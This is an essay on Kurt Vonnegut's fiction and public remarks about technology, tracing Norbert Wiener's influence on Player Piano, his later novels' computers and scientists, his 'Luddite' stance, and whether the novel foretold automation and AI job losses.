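Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Vonnegut names him in the first chapter of *Player Piano*. Paul's secretary, Katharine Finch, admires a passage in his speech about how the First Industrial Revolution devalued muscle work and the second devalued routine mental work. Paul calls this "old, old stuff" because Wiener wrote it in the 1940s. Katharine asks whether there will be a third revolution. If she means machines that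 devalue human thinking, Paul supposes, it has been going on for some time, and computers like EPICAC already do this in specialised fields. He hopes not to be "around long enough to see that final step".

The first two revolutions come from Wiener, who is openly credited, and the third is an extension that Paul makes up on the spot. The scholar David Hughes, whom Morse quotes, thinks that Vonnegut worked from Wiener's popular 1950 book, *The Human Use of Human Beings*, and not from the more technical *Cybernetics* of 1948. Paul's date fits *Cybernetics* better, but Vonnegut could have known when the idea was new without reading that book.

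Besides the list of revolutions, Vonnegut took from Wiener a comparison with slavery, which he made into a running joke. In the popular book, Wiener (1950) warned that labour which competes with slave labour "must accept the economic conditions of slave labor", and by slaves he meant machines. The Shah of Bratpuhr, touring America, sees a road gang and asks who owns these slaves. His State Department guide explains that they are citizens, and then that they are average men. The Shah's language has no word for an average man, so he keeps using *Takaru*, which means slave, for every American he meets outside the elite.

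In a harsher sentence from *Cybernetics*, which Morse quotes, Wiener wrote that the average person of mediocre attainments will have "nothing to sell" that is worth anyone's money. His answer was a society founded on values other than buying and selling. Vonnegut imagined Ilium with only half of that remedy. The government feeds people whether or not they have anything to sell, but nobody has given them another way to judge their own worth.

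According to Moon Traveller Herald (2024), a personal blog, Wiener read the galleys of Player Piano and objected to a character named after his friend John von Neumann. The blog gives no source, so the story needs confirmation.

### Bud Calhoun and the Reverend Lasher

Bud Calhoun, the manager of Ilium's petroleum terminal and the best inventor in town, builds a device that runs the terminal "a whole lot better than Ah did it", as he says in his Georgia accent. The personnel machines then abolish his job classification, which puts seventy-two men out of work, including Bud. The suggestion scheme awards him five hundred dollars. He would like to move into design, but his test shows no aptitude for it, and nobody will overrule the test on the evidence of his invention.

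While asking for work in Paul's office, Bud notices that it takes three people six minutes to let a visitor through the gate. Katharine protests that her decisions need more than routine thought. Bud imagines a box with five buttons for the visitor's rank, four for the purpose of the visit, and a red and a green light. The twenty combinations would handle the biggest part of her job, and she cries. Paul remarks that they could also pin a memo to the guardhouse wall. Robotics Through Science Fiction, a site by a robotics teacher, describes the novel's theme as the idea that individual intelligence and creativity are "a comforting lie" people tell themselves about being irreplaceable. This fits Katharine exactly but Bud less well, because he really is creative. His creativity does him no good, and he ends up supervising projects for the Reeks and Wrecks.

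James Lasher, a minister and anthropologist who serves the Corps as a chaplain, makes the fullest argument against the system. He says that Americans learned for generations to worship competition, productivity and usefulness, that the engineers then took away their part in the economy, and that what is left is "just about zero". Paul objects that people complained about their jobs when they had them. Lasher replies that the loss began much earlier. Even during the Second World War, he says, half the workers did not understand the machines they tended, and advertisements gave managers and engineers all the credit. He expects a false messiah to promise people "the feeling of being needed on earth".

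Lasher is unreliable. When he first meets Paul, he presents himself as a worried father whose son has failed the college test, in which six hundred candidates competed for twenty-seven places. The next day he tells Paul that the boy has hanged himself, then admits that he never had a son and only wanted to see how a "superbrain" worked. AEI's post nevertheless counts him among the fathers. He also says that the masses give him a pain, and Paul suspects that he rather likes the idea of a bloody uprising. Lasher and Vonnegut both studied anthropology, but Lasher has the master's degree that Vonnegut lacked when he wrote the novel, and the shared subject is not a good reason to treat him as Vonnegut.

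The plot still supports Lasher's argument. When Paul's car breaks down, a man from the Corps who was a millwright for eight years cuts a new fuel pump gasket out of the sweatband of his hat. The others crowd round to hand him tools or find something else to tighten. He calls the five dollars Paul gives him the "first money I've earned in five years", but his keep is already provided, and he is pleased because he could fix the car. Vonnegut himself agreed with Lasher on this point in 1973, when he told Standish that letting a clicking box make all the decisions had not been vicious, but that it was hard on people who "got their dignity from their jobs".

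In *Player Piano*, the Shah wants someone to ask the computer EPICAC what people are for. Everyone in Ilium can say what a machine is for, and the engineers habitually judge people the same way. The question is therefore a fair one to put to the engineers, but they have no answer ready.

### The orange soda machine

Paul first tries to escape on his own. He dreams of living with Anita somewhere outside society, by their hands and wits, then notices that the only callus on his hands comes from holding a pencil. He settles on a farm whose deed requires it to stay old-fashioned, but he cannot run it, and it disgusts Anita.

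Lasher's underground movement, the Ghost Shirt Society, then drugs him and makes him its figurehead because everyone knows his name. Other people write his letters. The police catch him and put him on trial, but a riot sets him free. The crowd wrecks the automatic factories and then, though the leaders had not intended it, whatever else it can find, useful or not. Soldiers surround the town.

In the ruins, the leaders find a crowd around a broken orange soda machine that Bud Calhoun is getting to work. The man who made the gasket was miserable when Paul last saw him, but now he is beaming. Paul supposes this is because he is again doing what he most likes doing with his hands, replacing men like himself with machines. In his review, reprinted in Book Marks' *A 1952 Review of Kurt Vonnegut's First Novel*, Hicks says the leaders surrender because they find their followers making gadgets out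 of the scraps. The soldiers presumably also contributed to the surrender.

Electric Literature's *How Kurt Vonnegut Predicted the Automation Crisis* (2019) reads the failed revolt as proof that machine-breaking is as much a dead end as more automation. That is right, but the soda machine the rebels repair afterward is better evidence than their defeat by the army, which would only prove that they were outnumbered. A Luddite, as people now use the word, thinks of machines as something the other side has imposed. In Ilium, people in Homestead want to build machines as much as people across the river do, and that wish is hard to separate from the skill that the displaced men are so unhappy not to use. If they smashed every machine, they would greatly enjoy rebuilding them, and would be out of work again once they finished.

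Morse thinks Bud confuses means with ends and has himself become a *Takaru*, the slave of the machine. A kinder reading is that mending a soda machine by hand is skilled work, and that a town that kept its own machines going might be quite a good place to live. Vonnegut leaves room for this reading for about a page, but nobody in the crowd asks whether the town needs the machine, and Bud has never asked that about anything he built.

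Paul finds the machines "entertaining and delightful" and would like a composer to write a suite based on the noise of Building 58. In a foreword, Vonnegut says that in 1952 "our lives and freedom depend largely" on managers and engineers, and hopes that God will help them. AEI's post takes this hope as sincere. It may be, but Vonnegut was also worried about his brother's job at General Electric and may have been polite partly to protect it.

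### Scientists who refuse and scientists who do not ask

Lasher exempts scientists from his criticism. He says they "simply add to knowledge" and that the trouble comes from how people use it. Vonnegut was less forgiving in his stories about scientists.

"Report on the Barnhouse Effect" (1950) is about a professor who can move things with his mind. He discovers the power as a private in the army, when he rolls ten sevens in a row with a pair of dice, a one in sixty million chance. With practice he can knock down buildings miles away. The military tests him on rockets, bombers and 120 target ships, and he destroys or disarms them all from a couch. He slips away while the generals celebrate, leaving a note in which he calls himself "the first superweapon with a conscience". He plans to stay in hiding, disarm the world and enforce the decisions of the United Nations.

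Strand, in *The ‘Rebellious Scientist’ Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut*, identifies Wiener as a model for Barnhouse, in addition to Bernard's troubles with the Army. An aircraft company researcher had asked Wiener for a wartime paper on controlled missiles. Wiener (1947) refused in *A Scientist Rebels*, an open letter in *The Atlantic*, arguing that releasing information about a weapon makes it "practically certain that that weapon will be used". Strand says that the letter made a big impression in Schenectady. Barnhouse's refusal closely resembles Wiener's, with one large difference. Wiener admitted that the company could get the paper elsewhere with enough effort, so he was refusing only as a matter of form. Vonnegut made Barnhouse's refusal effective by keeping the discovery in his head, so that no one else had the weapon once he left. This also gave one unelected professor power over every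 government on earth, which the story treats as a good thing.

By *Cat's Cradle* (1963), Vonnegut had stopped hoping for a scientist like Barnhouse. Felix Hoenikker, a father of the atomic bomb based in good part on Langmuir, invents ice-nine because a general is tired of Marines getting stuck in mud. Hoenikker finds the problem amusing. When another scientist remarks that science has now known sin, Hoenikker asks what sin is. He dies without warning anyone about ice-nine, his three children divide it up and trade it for love or a job, and some falls into the sea by accident. The oceans freeze even though neither Hoenikker nor his children want to hurt anybody, and even though Hoenikker would pass Lasher's test, since all he does is add to knowledge.

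The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vonnegut, Kurt, Jr* contrasts Hoenikker with Bokonon, the founder of an openly fake religion that makes life bearable. Bokonon is much more likeable, and readers often quote him as though he were the author. But the harmless lies he teaches do nothing to stop ice-nine.

### Computers, robots and people with no purpose

Vonnegut's first EPICAC, in the 1950 story of that name, is a giant computer that the military has ordered for war work. One of its operators, who is in love with a colleague, asks it for help and passes off the poems it writes her as his own. The computer has fallen in love with her too. When he tells it that women cannot love machines and that this is fate, it burns itself out overnight, leaving him enough anniversary poems for five hundred years. The operator behaves worse than the computer throughout. Two years later, in *Player Piano*,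 Vonnegut gave the name to the machine in the caverns, which has no feelings. He needed a rejected lover for the story and a planner no one could argue with for the novel, so neither machine can be taken as his opinion of computers.

*The Sirens of Titan* (1959) contains a reply to the Shah. In a passage Morse quotes, living creatures on the planet Tralfamadore build machines to free themselves for higher purposes. No purpose they find is high enough, so they ask the machines to work out their highest purpose. The machines report that the creatures have none. The creatures start killing one another, but they are bad at it and hand that job to the machines too. The rest of the plot extends the insult to humans, whose purpose turns out to be delivering a spare part. The machines of Tralfamadore have steered human history so that a boy will carry a small piece of metal to Titan, a moon of Saturn,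 where their messenger needs it to repair his spaceship. Stonehenge was a message telling him that the part was on its way.

Kilgore Trout, the failed science fiction writer who appears in several of the novels, asks in *God Bless You, Mr. Rosewater* (1965) how to love people who have no use, which is the most direct statement of the problem in Vonnegut's fiction. In *Breakfast of Champions* (1973), Trout has written a novel in the form of a letter from the Creator, telling the reader that he is the only creature with free will and that everyone else is a robot. Dwayne Hoover, a car dealer who is going mad, believes it and starts hitting people, reasoning that robots cannot feel pain. Vonnegut half believed the idea himself and wrote the novel partly to get rid of it. In the preface he says that he tends to think of human beings as rubbery test tubes with chemical reactions inside. Later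 in the book, where he appears as a character, he gives up this view after hearing a painter argue that awareness is the sacred part of any living thing.

In *Galápagos* (1985), Zenji Hiroguchi has invented Mandarax, a pocket-sized machine that translates speech and diagnoses diseases. He has also programmed it to teach ikebana, the Japanese art of flower arranging, which is his wife Hisako's job. In a passage Morse quotes, her self-respect is "severely crippled" by a little black box that can do her job in a thousand languages. Her situation resembles Rudy Hertz's, but Rudy was old and pleased, and strangers made his recording. Hisako is still working when her own husband replaces her, and she teaches an art, which is what people in Ilium might have hoped to take up once machines ran the factories. The narrator, the ghost of Trout's son, blames everything on the oversized human brain and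 is happy to see evolution shrink it over the next million years. It would be rash to assume that Vonnegut was recommending this.

*Hocus Pocus* (1990) has a program called GRIOT. A user types in a few facts about a person, such as age, race, schooling and drug use, and it makes up the life that such a person is likely to lead. It resembles the personnel card that ended Bud Calhoun's career, except that the card had power over him, because the machines in Ilium used the holes in it to reject him. GRIOT is a game, and nobody has to do what it predicts. If its guesses are good anyway, it is because a few facts already settle so much of a person's life, without any influence from the program.

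## Vonnegut as a public critic of technology, and how his critics answer

From 1969 until the year before he died, Vonnegut criticized technology in his own voice in speeches, interviews and essays. He complained about weapons, about machines that take the dignity out of work, and about screens that replace company and imagination. He sometimes conflated these complaints, although an argument against missiles does not apply to word processors.

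### The virtuous physicist

In February 1969, a few weeks before *Slaughterhouse-Five* came out, Vonnegut spoke to a meeting of physicists in New York. He later reprinted the speech as an address to the American Physical Society, but *State and Society*, a Physics Today news column from that April, reports that his hosts were the American Association of Physics Teachers, who had asked three outsiders to talk about science. He probably confused the two societies because they held a joint banquet in New York that month, recorded in the American Institute of Physics' *Banquet of the American Physical Society* (1969).

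A humanistic physicist, Vonnegut told them, watches people, listens to them, and wishes them and their planet well. If he comes across a technique that would obviously hurt people, he tells nobody, knowing that a scientist can be "an accessory to murder most foul". Mental Floss' *Kurt Vonnegut and the Day Scientists Went on Strike* adds that many in the audience wore buttons against Sentinel, a planned missile defence system, and that organisers used the meeting to announce a research strike for 4 March. When a reporter asked Vonnegut afterwards what he meant by a virtuous physicist, he said, "One who declines to work on weapons." None of this seems to have shocked anybody, and according to Physics Today, the architect Arthur Drexler drew the strongest reaction by asserting that physicists disdain the use of models.

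The advice assumes that a physicist can tell in advance what will hurt people, but Vonnegut's own brother, Bernard, could not. In 1973 Vonnegut told Standish that he was proud of the "actual innocence" of Bernard's work on cloud seeding, even though its use over Indochina had recently shocked Bernard. The shock is a little surprising, since the Army had supplied the aircraft for Bernard's flights in the 1940s. Vonnegut said anybody could seed clouds, and he proposed starting in his own back yard with a "crummy smoke generator". Making snow does not obviously hurt people, so a virtuous physicist would have had no reason to keep it quiet. Vonnegut called it "a law of life" that people will use violently whatever can be used violently. If he was right, one scientist's silence does little good if someone else finds the same thing.

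Vonnegut thought that scientists had stopped being innocent. He said that around 1949 even the atomic bomb had made no impression on the scientists he knew at General Electric, "but then they all woke up." His example was Norbert Wiener's refusal to give any more information to industry or the government, which he placed "several years ago". But Wiener's letter of refusal came out in 1947, two years before the time Vonnegut was describing, and Strand says that people in Schenectady noticed it. Not everyone had woken up by 1973, either. Vonnegut saw in Wernher von Braun, who built rockets for Hitler and later for NASA, "a heartless sort of innocence" that would let a man invent the electric chair as an act of good citizenship.

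Vonnegut dated his disillusionment with science to 1945. Vonnegut (1970) told the graduating class at Bennington College that he had grown up expecting scientific truth to make everyone happy and comfortable, but that when he was twenty-one (he was actually twenty-two) "we dropped scientific truth on Hiroshima". By his own account, he became disillusioned well before the scientists whose publicity he went on to write.

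By the 1980s Vonnegut was asking for something stronger than private conscience. In *Fates Worse Than Death*, Vonnegut (1991) printed a speech he had given in 1985 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where his brother Bernard took his doctorate. He told the students that most of them would have to make somebody else's technological dreams come true. Bernard had gone to work for a bottle manufacturer in Butler, Pennsylvania, but Vonnegut said that if he had taken a job in Germany, he would have been working on Hitler's dreams. Chemists as well educated as Bernard supplied the gas for the death camps, and architects as capable as Vonnegut's father and grandfather designed the buildings. Vonnegut had recently visited Auschwitz and Birkenau, and he graded them A-plus as solutions to the problem their designers had been given.

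Vonnegut wanted the students to write an oath modelled on the one doctors take, and he offered "I will create no deadly substance or device" as a first draft. He admitted that doctors break theirs, but said that everyone then knows what to call them. The oath improves on the 1969 speech because it gives a scientist who refuses an order colleagues and a text to point to. It would not have helped with cloud seeding, because Bernard could have sworn it with a clear conscience and the Air Force would still have had the silver iodide.

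### Jobs, and the word "Luddite"

Late in 1995 the business magazine *Inc.* interviewed Vonnegut about technology. A College of Charleston bibliography lists the interview as "Vonnegut and Clancy on Technology", so he evidently shared it with the thriller writer Tom Clancy. In 2011, on the anniversary of Vonnegut's death, The Next Web reposted his half in *R.I.P. Kurt Vonnegut, Our Beloved Luddite*.

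Vonnegut told the interviewer, David H. Freedman, that half of every inventor's duty is to make a product that is better and cheaper. The other half is to create a job that is more satisfying, and "we do only half of it". He disliked the British habit of declaring workers redundant. He said that people are born with a need to do something useful, and that nobody talks about what they are deprived of, only about what industries are deprived of.

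This demand is more practical than anything in *Player Piano*, and an engineer could act on it. But inventors rarely decide which of their inventions a factory buys, so Vonnegut's rule would have to apply to the customers too. General Electric, for example, stopped pushing record-playback, which needed a machinist, once it had a large order for numerical control.

Freedman also asked Vonnegut about being called a Luddite. "Oh, I welcome it," he said. Ten years later, he expanded that answer into a chapter of *A Man Without a Country* (2005). He tells the story of Ned Ludd, who smashed the mechanical looms that were going to make his skills worthless, and of the seventeen men whom the British government hanged for machine-breaking in 1813. In his account, a Luddite is a tradesman with a family to feed, and hating novelty has little to do with it. Rudy Hertz had similar reason to resent the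 engineers, though they won his goodwill by buying him a beer.

Vonnegut's own claim to it is weaker. He wrote that progress had taken the typewriter from him, and with it the services of Carol Atkins, who used to retype his corrected pages and whose typing was now "worthless". Atkins had lost her living, whereas Vonnegut had lost a machine he was fond of. Like many people, he accepted the equipment he had learned on and objected to what came after it. He had told Standish in 1973 that the mechanical typewriter was "a wonderful thing" and that he had never heard of anybody's hands getting tired using one.

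The same chapter lists submarines with nuclear missiles and home computers together as "contraptions". Vonnegut includes computers because they "cheat you out of becoming". He has Bill Gates telling people to wait and see what their computer can become, when the person should be doing the becoming. Far Out's *Why Kurt Vonnegut thought Bill Gates was the enemy of human pride* quotes a 2000 interview in which he attributed different words to Gates, so this is presumably a paraphrase of advertising. The list is a bad argument, since the submarines and computers have little in common except that he disliked them. The remark about becoming is better. He says that people become what they were born to be "through the work that you do", which is the complaint about Rudy's lathe applied to office work.

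### The envelope

Vonnegut liked to tell a story about buying an envelope, from which he concluded that "electronic communities build nothing." His wife points out that he is not a poor man and could have a thousand delivered. He goes out for one anyway, chats with people queuing for lottery tickets, admires the jewel between the shopkeeper's eyes, and walks on to the post office, where he is secretly in love with the clerk. He posts his pages to Carol and goes home, having had a hell of a good time.

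Vonnegut had already said that line to Freedman in 1995, including the part about the envelope, though people usually quote it from the 2005 book. Social media did not yet exist, and he was criticizing the "information superhighway", as politicians and businessmen then called the coming network. He predicted that it would be "two lanes loaded with tollgates" and would tell people what to look for. He said he remembered when television was supposed to teach his children Korean and trigonometry.

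Vonnegut thought television had done a different kind of harm by removing the need to develop an imagination. He argued that nobody is born with one. Parents and teachers build it by giving a child a simple story about a girl whose dog has died and asking whether it makes the child want to cry. With practice, a reader can picture the Battle of Waterloo from twenty-six letters, ten numbers and about eight punctuation marks. Because professional shows supply the actors, sets and music, he said, nobody needs to build the "imagination circuit" any more. People who have it can see stories in a face, but to everyone else "a face will just be a face". Vonnegut offered no evidence for this claim about child development, though it could be tested, unlike most of what he said about computers.

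Vonnegut's case for books is hard to reconcile with his case for company, as a student pointed out to him that September. The student, Justin Hall, who already ran a personal website, heard him speak at Lebanon Valley College in Pennsylvania and wrote up the evening from notes in *vonnegutted* (Hall, 1995). Vonnegut called the computer age "a calamity" and told the envelope story. At the reception, Hall argued that computers could extend a person's family. "Those people aren't real," Vonnegut said. Hall asked about a child dying of leukaemia in hospital who types to people all over the world until the end. Vonnegut objected that people sit in one place when they use computers, and Hall replied that the same was true of writing a novel.

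Vonnegut answered that a book was meditation, which lowers the blood pressure. He then grabbed Hall by the hair, shook Hall's head, demanded, "Can you get this from a computer?" and left. Hall wondered afterwards whether you could get it from a novel. Hall also wrote that he couldn't afford to pay someone to retype his pages. Hall had the better argument, though the only account of the exchange is his. Reading is about as solitary as typing, so someone who objects mainly to loneliness has no obvious reason to prefer it.

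Vonnegut may have softened a little toward technology. In August 2006, aged eighty-three, he gave an interview inside the virtual world Second Life to an audience of about a hundred avatars, according to Vice's *Kurt Vonnegut’s Last Interview Was in Second Life*. The Marginalian's *Kurt Vonnegut Interviewed on NPR Inside Second Life* (2011) quotes him as conceding that such technologies could give individuals a better life. "I love cell phones," he added, because he saw people walking around with them, gesturing, happy and proud. He may have been teasing or being polite to his hosts, but he was judging technology as he had in the envelope story, by whether people seemed to be enjoying each other.

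### How hostile he was

Much other evidence counts against calling Vonnegut a Luddite in the modern sense. In *How to Be a Wise Guy or a Wise Girl*, he told graduates in 1981 that the information revolution was the "astonishing fact" that human beings can know what they're talking about if they want to. In 2005 he was still angry with leaders who preferred guessing. In the book that contains the Luddite chapter, he also said that novels without technology "misrepresent life" as badly as the Victorians did by leaving out sex. He opposed the moon landings as a "vaudeville stunt", but he objected to the cost and the hurry, and he found the last launch "thunderingly beautiful" when he went to see it. He also gave computers some credit for his career. He told Standish that his publishers' computers showed bookshops kept reordering his cheap paperbacks, and that management then decided to find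 out what was in them.

Vonnegut said that letting a clicking box make all the decisions "wasn't a vicious thing to do." The idea made "perfect sense" to him, though he was sorry about what it did to people. It is fair to call him a critic of technology, but not an enemy of it.

He wanted company instead, and he was frank about how little he knew. When he told Standish that small communities would make people happier than new inventions could, Standish asked whether he had done any research on this. "No. I'm afraid to," Vonnegut said. "I might find out it wasn't true."

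### Progress or power

Patrick Deneen, a political theorist, takes the idea more seriously than Vonnegut did in that reply. In an essay for the Claremont Review of Books, he calls the denial of progress "a golden thread" in Vonnegut's work and credits him with an "intuitive Aristotelianism". By this he means a belief that people have natural ends, such as a useful role in a community and ties between the generations, and that technology does harm when it frustrates them, however kind the intention. Deneen thinks Vonnegut worried most about technology used by well-meaning people. One of his examples is the story "Tomorrow and Tomorrow and Tomorrow", in which a drug stops ageing. The old keep the money, the votes and the best rooms, while several generations of their descendants crowd into the rest of the apartment.

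Deneen's best evidence is a 1971 address in which Vonnegut claimed that people are "chemically engineered to live in folk societies" as fish are to live in clean water. Deneen takes "chemicals" to be a mock-scientific word for nature. That is a good reading of the speech, but it fits Vonnegut's other remarks of the time less well. In 1973 he said that writers should be agents of change, for the better if possible. He also said that thousands of different cultures "all work pretty well", which he found hopeful because it meant that Americans could stop living as they did. He had taken Ritalin for depression and was impressed that a pill the size of a pinhead could cheer him up. None of this suggests that he thought human nature set firm limits on what anyone should change.

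Deneen's favourite example also involves a machine. In *Slapstick* (1976), a president gives every American a new middle name, and with it thousands of instant relatives whom they can ask for help. This was Vonnegut's most detailed plan for curing loneliness, and when he outlined it to Standish three years before the novel, the Social Security Administration's computers handed out the names.

Readers on the left see American society, more than its machines, as Vonnegut's target. A writer for CounterPunch, who had interviewed Vonnegut in 1985, admired his "unwavering attack" on the "American way of life", of which machines are at most one part. Vonnegut said plenty to support this reading. The MIT speech is mostly about bosses. Hall reports that Vonnegut said in 1995 that big money was behind computers, "to knock you down to a minimum wage". In 1972 he wanted the Democratic candidate for vice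 president to tell voters that the rich kept them lonesome on purpose, at home in front of the television, because lonesome people are easy to manipulate.

The political reading is the stronger one for weapons, because the chemist in Butler and the chemist in Germany had the same training but worked for different people. It explains *Player Piano* poorly, where the government taxes the machines and looks after everyone they displace, and people are still miserable. Sharing out the money more fairly would not give the man who made the gasket anything to do. Deneen recognizes this when he writes that the people of Ilium are divided between "those accorded dignity and those denied it".

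### *Player Piano* as a forecast

Vonnegut told Standish that artists were like the canaries miners used to carry, which collapsed before the men noticed any gas. An artist's warning need not include a date, so it would be unfair to judge *Player Piano* as an employment forecast. But admirers have praised the novel for years as a prediction, which can be checked.

Mass unemployment did not follow. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 60 million Americans in work in 1952 and about 161 million in 2024, and even factory employment kept growing until 1979. Vonnegut's fear dated from the Depression, when as a boy he had listened to thousands of people who could no longer follow their trades. "The machines fired everybody," he said of that time. In fact, a collapse in spending and credit caused most of those job losses, and the jobs came back. In the novel he imagined the same idleness,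 but caused by machines and without the hunger. It could last only if no new kinds of work replaced the old, and new kinds kept appearing after 1952.

One defence of Vonnegut is that Ilium does not have mass unemployment either. Men who lose their jobs to machines join the army or the Reeks and Wrecks, both of which pay them, so a government statistician would count them as employed. Vonnegut foresaw a great deal of work that nobody needs, and the number of people with jobs cannot settle whether he was right. This defence also means that a fall in employment would do little to confirm the novel.

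Vonnegut predicted more accurately who would be in charge. A contributor to The Engines of Our Ingenuity, who first read the novel in college, found the idea of engineers rising to wealth and prestige quite funny until Bill Gates became the richest person in the world.

The evidence on AI in 2026 is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in a paper whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, found employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs 19 per cent below that of their peers. Head Topics reported in November 2026 that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else was at least partly responsible. Neither result matches Ilium, though the American one somewhat resembles an earlier stage of it, in which people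 already employed keep their jobs and young people cannot get in. In Ilium, a test keeps them out, but the employment gap does not by itself show what is keeping them out in America.

Writers have nevertheless gone back to the novel. In 2019 Electric Literature credited Vonnegut with predicting "the automation crisis", and in 2023 the AEI post revisited him for "the age of AI". Calling the novel a prediction overlooks the nearly seventy years in which the crisis did not arrive. David Price's essay uses the safer word "warned" in its title.

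Another difficulty with the comparison to AI is that Ilium's machines mainly replace manual and routine clerical work. The tape can only repeat what Rudy did on one afternoon, and EPICAC does very large calculations. *Player Piano* gives only a few lines, in its first chapter, to machines that devalue thinking in general, so anyone who applies the novel to AI is relying on a subject it barely covers. Vonnegut came closer to that subject elsewhere, with the first EPICAC's love poems and with Mandarax, the device in *Galápagos* that teaches flower arranging.
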